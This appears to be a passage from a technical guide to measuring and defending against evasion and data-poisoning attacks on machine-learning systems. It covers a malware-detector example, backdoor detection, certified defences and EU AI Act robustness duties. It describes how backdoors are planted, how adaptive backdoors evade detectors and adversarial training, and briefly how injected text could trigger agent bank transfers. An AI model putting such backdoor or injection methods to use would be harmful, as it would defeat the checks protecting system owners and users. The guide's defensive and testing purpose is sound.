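| Success rate in simulation | 2% per attempt | 90% once he has access |
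| Loss from each success | $500 | $2,000,000 |
| Calculation for one year | 12,000 × 0.02 × $500 | 0.01 × 0.9 × $2,000,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $120,000 | $18,000 |

Evasion costs more than six times as much here, although poisoning has by far the higher success rate. But the order depends on the chance of access. The two losses are equal when

chance of access = $120,000 / (0.9 × $2,000,000) = 6.7%

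Above that chance of access, poisoning is the more expensive threat. No attack simulator measures the chance of access, because a poisoning simulation starts by giving the attacker access. The simulation measures the success rate, which has a smaller effect on the estimated loss. Varying the success rate from 50% to 100% gives a poisoning loss of $10,000 to $20,000, while varying the chance of access from 0.1% to 10% gives a loss of $1,800 to $180,000. Twenty more training runs would narrow only the range that comes from the success rate.

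The evasion figure also implicitly assumes that every successful attempt causes a new loss. Suppose the 12,000 attempts are 100 tries with each of 120 malicious programs, and each program can do its damage only once. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, about 104 of the 120 programs get through and the yearly loss is about $52,000. The order then reverses at a 2.9% chance of access.

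An average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. In the original example, evasion causes around 240 small losses a year, which a company can budget for, while poisoning costs nothing in 99.1% of years and $2,000,000 in the others. A company that couldn't survive a $2,000,000 loss has good reason to worry about poisoning even if an attacker has only a 1% chance of access.

### A pipeline that can be poisoned and a model that has been

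When a company poisons a test copy of its training data, it learns whether its pipeline would produce a backdoored model from that data, but not whether the model it is about to release contains a backdoor. A pipeline can be easy to poison even if nobody has tried, and one that resisted every simulated attack may still have produced a backdoored model if a real attacker used a different method.

The simulation is unlikely to reveal an existing backdoor. If an attacker had already poisoned the malware company's 200,000 files, both the clean baseline models and the deliberately poisoned models would probably have learned the attacker's backdoor. The company compares the two groups using its own trigger, so the comparison would not reveal the attacker's backdoor.

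To assess the release model, the company has to examine that model and its data, for example with a backdoor detector. It can use poisoned test copies to measure how often the detector recognises a known backdoor. Suppose the detector catches 90% of backdoored test models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that 10 in every 1,000 release models contain a backdoor. As with the poisoned files earlier, most of the flagged models would be false alarms. But among the models it cleared, the share with a backdoor would fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

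That reassurance depends on the real backdoor resembling the simulated ones. Qi and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks that a backdoor designed to avoid detection can sharply reduce a detector's success. If the detector caught only 10% of such backdoors, 9 of the 10 compromised models would pass. About 0.95% of the cleared models would still be compromised, so the company would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

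### Research on turning test results into risk estimates

FRAME, the ranking method from the second section, is one attempt to estimate risk from success rates, but its score out of 10 is neither a probability nor a sum of money. Only 4% of the records in Shapira and colleagues' collection of published attacks concern availability, so the estimates for those attacks are based on less evidence. An owner who has simulation results for their own system would do better to use those than the published rates.

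*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts how failures grow with use. Developers test a language model on perhaps a thousand prompts, while users send billions. A prompt that produced a safe answer in the test may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues measure that chance for each test prompt and look at how the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows.

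Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest chance tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives a forecast exponent of 2.25, or about 1 in 180, for the worst of 10,000 prompts. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about 1 in 49. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

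This is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but a tenfold error in either direction would reverse the order in the expected-loss table. The method also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same source as those in the test and that attackers don't adapt. A determined attacker would violate both assumptions, so the forecasts are better suited to large numbers of ordinary users.

Chouldechova and colleagues object to many risk comparisons before any loss is calculated, because the success rates may not measure what people think they measure. A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look more vulnerable. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet it reports success rates of 46% and 60%, because it misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.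 A "success" may also do no harm, in which case multiplying the success rate by $500 would count losses that nobody suffers. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test and found only one for which an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Herley raises a more fundamental objection, that if nobody can observe that a system is secure, ranking security measures comes down to a subjective comparison of assumptions. The 6.7% threshold seems to support him, since the order of the two threats depends on a number the owner has to guess. But his argument concerns claims with no time limit. A forecast that the company will lose about $120,000 to evasion next year has one, so the company can check it against its actual losses, provided it notices the successful attacks.

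The estimate for poisoning has a time limit too, but checking it takes far longer. A company would need 44 years without an attacker gaining access to its training data before it could say with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below 6.7%. It would also have to be sure of noticing every intrusion. Forty-four similar companies could collect the same evidence in one year if they shared their records and their risks were independent. Until companies do that, an owner can still calculate the threshold and judge whether the chance of access is likely to be above or below it, which is easier than estimating the chance itself.

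## Planning defences from the results

An attack success rate shows how serious a weakness is, but choosing a defence also requires knowing how the attacks worked. The tester should therefore keep every altered input that succeeded in an evasion attack. For poisoning, the owner needs to know how many poisoned examples the attack required and how they could have entered the training data.

### Measures against evasion

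Suppose the malware company's test gets 45 of 300 blocked programs past the detector, three times as many as its specification allows. In 38 of the 45, the simulator added bytes after the end of the program's code. The company could add an input check that removes such bytes before classification, which would undo those 38 attacks and leave 7. The check takes little computing, but some harmless installers keep data at the end of the file, so the company has to measure clean accuracy again. It should also expect more than 7 successes once an attacker learns about the check and puts the bytes elsewhere.

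Query limits slow down the attacker's search, so they make sense if most successful attacks took many queries. If a typical successful attack took 600 queries, cutting each of the attacker's ten accounts from 100 files a month to 20 would stretch it from under a month to three months, and the detector would change several times during that period. The lower limit would also restrict honest customers who have more than 20 files a month to check. A limit barely affects a transfer attack, so the company should simulate a transfer attack before relying on the limit.

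Human review helps if the altered programs end up close to the decision boundary. Suppose the detector blocks files that score above 0.5, and 30 of the 45 programs score between 0.4 and 0.5. The company could send every file in that range to an analyst. If 2% of the 20,000 new files each month fall in that range, analysts would have 400 more files to review, or about 67 hours of work a month at ten minutes per file. An attacker can respond by pushing the score below 0.4.

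Adversarial training suits cases where the successful changes vary too much for one check to catch. The developer minimises the loss on attacked inputs:

minimise, over the parameters w, the sum over all training examples of max L(x + δ, y, w), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

At each step, the training program attacks the examples using the current parameters, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples. With a five-step PGD attack, this takes about six gradient computations per example instead of one, and Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes far more computation overall. For malware, the altered examples should be working programs, because a detector trained only on altered feature lists may still fail against real files.

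The other cost is clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but would get wrong after some change within ε. For RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leader under L∞, measured natural error is 6.3% and measured boundary error is 20.0%, a total of 26.3%. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, lets the developer reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

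For a language-model agent, the most useful check may be outside the model, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions does not reliably protect against injection. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security organisation, recommends sending forged tool calls directly to the access-control layer. If a test shows that injected text can trigger bank transfers, the owner can write code that holds any payment to a new account until the user confirms it, though this adds a step to legitimate payments.

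### Measures against poisoning

In the malware company's poisoning test, 1,000 poisoned files raised the pass rate of triggered programs by about 30 percentage points. If 100 files had no measurable effect, the company could try to keep any one attacker below that number.

The company should limit how many files from one account the training set contains at any time, rather than how many it accepts each month. If it accepts ten files a month from each account and each file stays in the set for ten months, an attacker with ten accounts can build up 1,000 files. If the set can contain only ten files from each account, the same attacker can contribute 100. With this limit, the company loses some data from its largest customers, and it has to notice when one person opens many accounts. Five training runs in which the attack failed with 100 files are weak evidence that this number is safe, so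 the company should train more models with 100 poisoned files before relying on the limit.

Data cleaning is worthwhile if the attack success rate falls after the company retrains on the cleaned data. The detector in the earlier example left 100 poisoned files, which would be few enough to lower the rate here. But deleting everything it flagged would also remove 5% of the clean files, probably including unusual harmless ones that the model needs in its training data. The company could have analysts check the flagged files instead, but the labour would cost much more.

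Robust training changes how the model learns so that a few bad examples have less influence. It makes most sense when the owner can't control who contributes data and tests show that a few examples are enough for an attack. It usually lowers accuracy on clean data, sometimes greatly.

With gated retraining, the company releases a new model only after it passes tests on trusted data that outsiders can't alter. This is a good defence against availability poisoning. Checking the results for each class separately can also reveal a clumsy backdoor. OWASP lists such performance tests as a way to detect poisoning, but a well-made backdoor will still pass them.

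The company could strengthen the gate by running the old detector beside the new one for a few months. An analyst would review any file that the old one blocks and the new one passes. Clean models blocked nearly all the triggered programs in the poisoning test, so most successful uses of that backdoor would be sent to an analyst. This works only if the old detector predates the poisoning, and it doubles the cost of running the service.

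A successful poisoning test also justifies preparing to undo an attack. The company has to keep earlier models and training sets, and record which account supplied each file. It can rehearse by planting 1,000 poisoned files in a test copy of the training set, deleting everything from the accounts that supplied them and retraining. The share of triggered programs that pass should fall back to about 2%, the rate for clean models. Restoring an old model is faster, but if an attack began in January and the company discovers it in June, the last clean detector predates months of new malware. Systems that retrieve documents need a similar rehearsal. OWASP advises checking that deleting a source document also removes it from the search index and any cache.

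### A certificate for a distance

The evidence for these measures comes from attacks that people have already run. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build such a defence from an ordinary classifier. To classify an input, the program makes many copies, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, no change with an L2 size below R can alter the answer:

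R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof relies on the fact that a small change to the input shifts the noisy copies only slightly. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, a change of size d lowers the top class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, this probability falls to one half when d is 0.64, and the answer can then flip.

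The two-feature classifier from earlier sections has a flat boundary, so it is a good check on the formula. The malicious item at (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 0.8. Noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5 × √5, or about 1.12, so 76% of the noisy copies count as malicious. The formula then gives R = 0.358, the same distance to the boundary that DeepFool found. Smoothing didn't make this classifier more robust, but it helps with neural networks, because their boundaries can bend close to an input in a few directions.

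Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results on ImageNet illustrate the trade-off between guaranteed robustness and accuracy, though they may no longer be the best available.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Correct and certified at this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255 each. The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows an L2 change of about 6.1 on a 224 by 224 pixel image. That is twice the largest radius in the table, so these certificates don't cover that budget.

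The program can only estimate p_A, so the guarantee has a small chance of error, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.1% per input. Certifying a large radius requires many noisy copies. If σ is 0.5 and all the copies get the same answer, 100 copies can certify a radius of about 0.75 and 100,000 copies about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, so a test set of 1,000 would take about 31 hours. Ordinary predictions with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds each, but the program returned no answer for 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%. An attacker can also try to create inputs for which the program returns no answer.

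Smoothing is worth considering if attacks in the evasion test succeed with small changes spread across an image or a sensor signal, and if the classifier stays accurate under noise. It doesn't suit the malware company, since adding random noise to every byte of a program makes no sense.

### A certificate for a number of examples

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee measured by the number of training examples added or removed, instead of by a distance. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of k partitions, based only on the example's content. The program trains one model on each partition, and the models vote. Adding or removing an example therefore affects only one partition and changes at most one vote.

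Suppose 35 models vote "malicious" and the runner-up class gets 10 votes. Each vote the attacker switches narrows the gap by two. After 12 switches the count is 23 to 22 and the prediction is still "malicious", but a 13th can change it. The prediction therefore withstands 12 added or removed examples. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an addition, which may affect two partitions, so the certificate covers only 6 altered examples.

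A second version defends against attackers who can change only labels. It keeps each relabelled example in its original partition and would withstand 12 changes in this case. Its models can also learn from all the training inputs without their labels, which makes them more accurate. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which half the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

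| Data | What the attacker changes | Partitions | Clean accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adds or removes images | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | Adds or removes images | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Road signs | Adds or removes images | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adds or removes images | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adds or removes images | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changes labels | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

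More partitions allow larger certificates, but each model then trains on less data and makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 250 made both figures worse. Nine images are only 0.018% of the training set, while the gradient-matching attacks used 500. The certificate doesn't guarantee protection against an attack of that size, though the attack might still fail against the voting models.

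Later work improves on the method without removing this limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that such voting schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible defence if they use the most data-efficient learning method. If that conjecture is right, large improvements will have to come from learning methods that need less data.

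Controlling the sources of training data can make a certificate practical. The malware company would need a lead of 2,000 votes to certify against 1,000 added files, and so at least 2,000 models trained on about 100 files each. If it first limits an attacker to 100 files, it needs a lead of only 200 votes, which it could get from 400 models trained on 500 files each if they vote 300 to 100.

The guarantee also covers removing files, so if an attacker has already added up to 12 files to the company's training set, a prediction with a 12-file certificate would have been the same without them. Simulated poisoning can't provide this assurance about the model the company is about to release. For the guarantee to cover backdoors, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean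 data.

| | Randomized smoothing | Deep Partition Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate limits | The L2 size of a change to the input | The number of training examples added or removed |
| Certainty | A chosen probability, such as 99.9% | Exact, provided that training always gives the same result from the same data |
| Main computing cost | Many runs of one model per prediction | Training k models and running all of them for each prediction |
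| Not covered | Poisoned training data | Changes to the input that fool clean models |

Neither certificate proves that the answer is correct. A smoothed model with a backdoor could have a large certified radius around an image containing the trigger, and the certified answer would be the one the attacker chose.

### When one defence weakens another

Adversarial training can make a model easier to poison. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small trigger on 5% of the training images without changing any labels, then trained one network normally and one adversarially.

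| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

An owner who ran only the evasion test would see a clear improvement on all three datasets. Adversarial training also strengthened the backdoor with less poison, raising its success rate from 15.2% to 88.9% when 1% of CIFAR-10 images were poisoned. Weng and colleagues tested a certified evasion defence as well, which also made the backdoor more successful.

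They explain this by the features that the networks learn. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns that an attacker could easily change and to rely on stronger ones. A trigger is a strong pattern that always appears with the same label, so the network learns it readily. The NeurIPS summary of the reviews of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) accepts that the effect is interesting but prefers the narrower claim that robust models use different features and so more often pick up triggers that match the image's true class. The wording matters because the main experiments used only these clean-label triggers.

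The trade-off also affected defences against backdoors. One method of finding poisoned images on ImageNet caught all of them in the normal network and about half in the adversarially trained one. A method that removes backdoors after training did better on the adversarially trained networks. With a complex trigger on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked 39.3% of the time in the normal network after this method was applied, compared with 1.2% in the adversarially trained one. However, the poisoned images were wrongly labelled for the normal networks and correctly labelled for the adversarially trained ones, which may explain some of these differences.

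*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the kind of adversarial training makes a large difference to how well it stops backdoors. On CIFAR-10, a patch trigger worked every time after L∞ training at 12/255 and almost never at 16/255, but by then clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%. Training on images whose pixels had been slightly moved by an attack cut the patch's success to 3.03% and kept clean accuracy at 84.21%, probably because the movement distorts the patch. That method did poorly against a faint trigger blended into the whole image, whereas L∞ training at 4/255 cut that trigger's success from 98.47% to 4.56%.

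The owner usually doesn't know which trigger an attacker will choose, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate of seven backdoor attacks from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. A method that repairs the model after training reduced the attack success rate to 7.77% and kept clean accuracy at 88.20%. It needs a small set of trusted clean data, and an owner who has such data may prefer it.

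Newer attacks can succeed despite adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tests a backdoor called Grond, whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. The paper reports that adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under PGD attacks on three network designs but didn't lower Grond's success rate. A company that adopts adversarial training should therefore repeat its poisoning test on the adversarially trained models, with more than one kind of trigger.

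Some measures help against both classes of attack. If the malware company cuts unused bytes off the end of every file, in training and in use, it also removes the 64-byte trigger in its poisoning test. The attacker would have to find another place for the trigger.

### Testing the defended system again

After adding a defence, the tester should run adaptive attacks against it, because the first test result can mislead. In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024), six types of defence weakened the backdoor attack, although many of them also reduced the model's accuracy on test data. The researchers then strengthened the attack against four of the six, and it worked better.

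OWASP advises attacking the system through the same interface that users have, with the production settings and filters on. The malware company's test should therefore include the input check and the analysts' queue. It should use 300 new programs, since the developers have seen the old ones and may have fitted the defence to them. If 12 get through, the detector passes, but the true evasion rate could be from about 2% to 7%. The company should also remeasure clean accuracy for each file type and recount false alarms.

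Evasion results are valid only until the company retrains the model, while poisoning results remain valid until it changes how it collects data or trains. Running the full poisoning test monthly would take 20 training runs each month, or 80 GPU-hours at four GPU-hours per run. The company can reduce this by choosing which tests to run based on what has changed.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
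| Monthly retraining with the same sources and settings | Clean accuracy; all saved evasions; a new evasion search |
| A new data source or new rules on who can contribute | All of the above, and the poisoning test with a new poison budget |
| Architecture, training settings or labelling | Both full tests |
| An input check or a data-cleaning step | Both full tests, with attacks adapted to the new step |

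### The release report

A release report should let someone who wasn't involved judge the results and repeat the tests. OWASP recommends giving success rates instead of a single pass or fail, and listing untested threats as findings. The malware company's report might contain these entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Detector version, settings, input check, and a snapshot of the training data and its sources |
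| Attacker | An outsider with ten accounts, 100 files a month each, who sees only labels |
| Clean accuracy | 97.0% before the defences, 96.7% after |
| Evasion | 12 of 300 new programs got through, with 10% added size and 1,000 queries each; the limit is 15 |
| Poisoning | With 100 poisoned files, none of 20 models learned the backdoor; the true share could be up to 14% |
| Strength of the tests | Adaptive attacks used, their settings, and the checks on them |
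| Certificates | None |
| Not tested | Insiders, altered source code, and attackers with more than ten accounts |
| Remaining risk | Who accepted it, and why |
| Next steps | Date of the next test, and how to restore an earlier model |

The company has to set its own limits on risk. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not recommend an acceptable level because it depends too much on the application. OWASP warns against dismissing a result that would cause severe harm just because it is rare.

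### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. A system that keeps learning after release needs safeguards against biased outputs feeding back into its future inputs.

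Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. "Where appropriate", the technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, confidentiality attacks, model flaws, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but the article doesn't prescribe an attack simulator, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

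These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
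| Systems under the product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those in medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the amendment also clarifies which existing systems qualify for a grace period. A general malware detector doesn't obviously belong in either row, but a model that screens job applications does.

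Compliance is hard to judge without agreed measurements. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in these provisions and hope their analysis will help the writers of the technical standards. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer yes after running a single weak attack, so a buyer should also ask for the threat model and attack settings.
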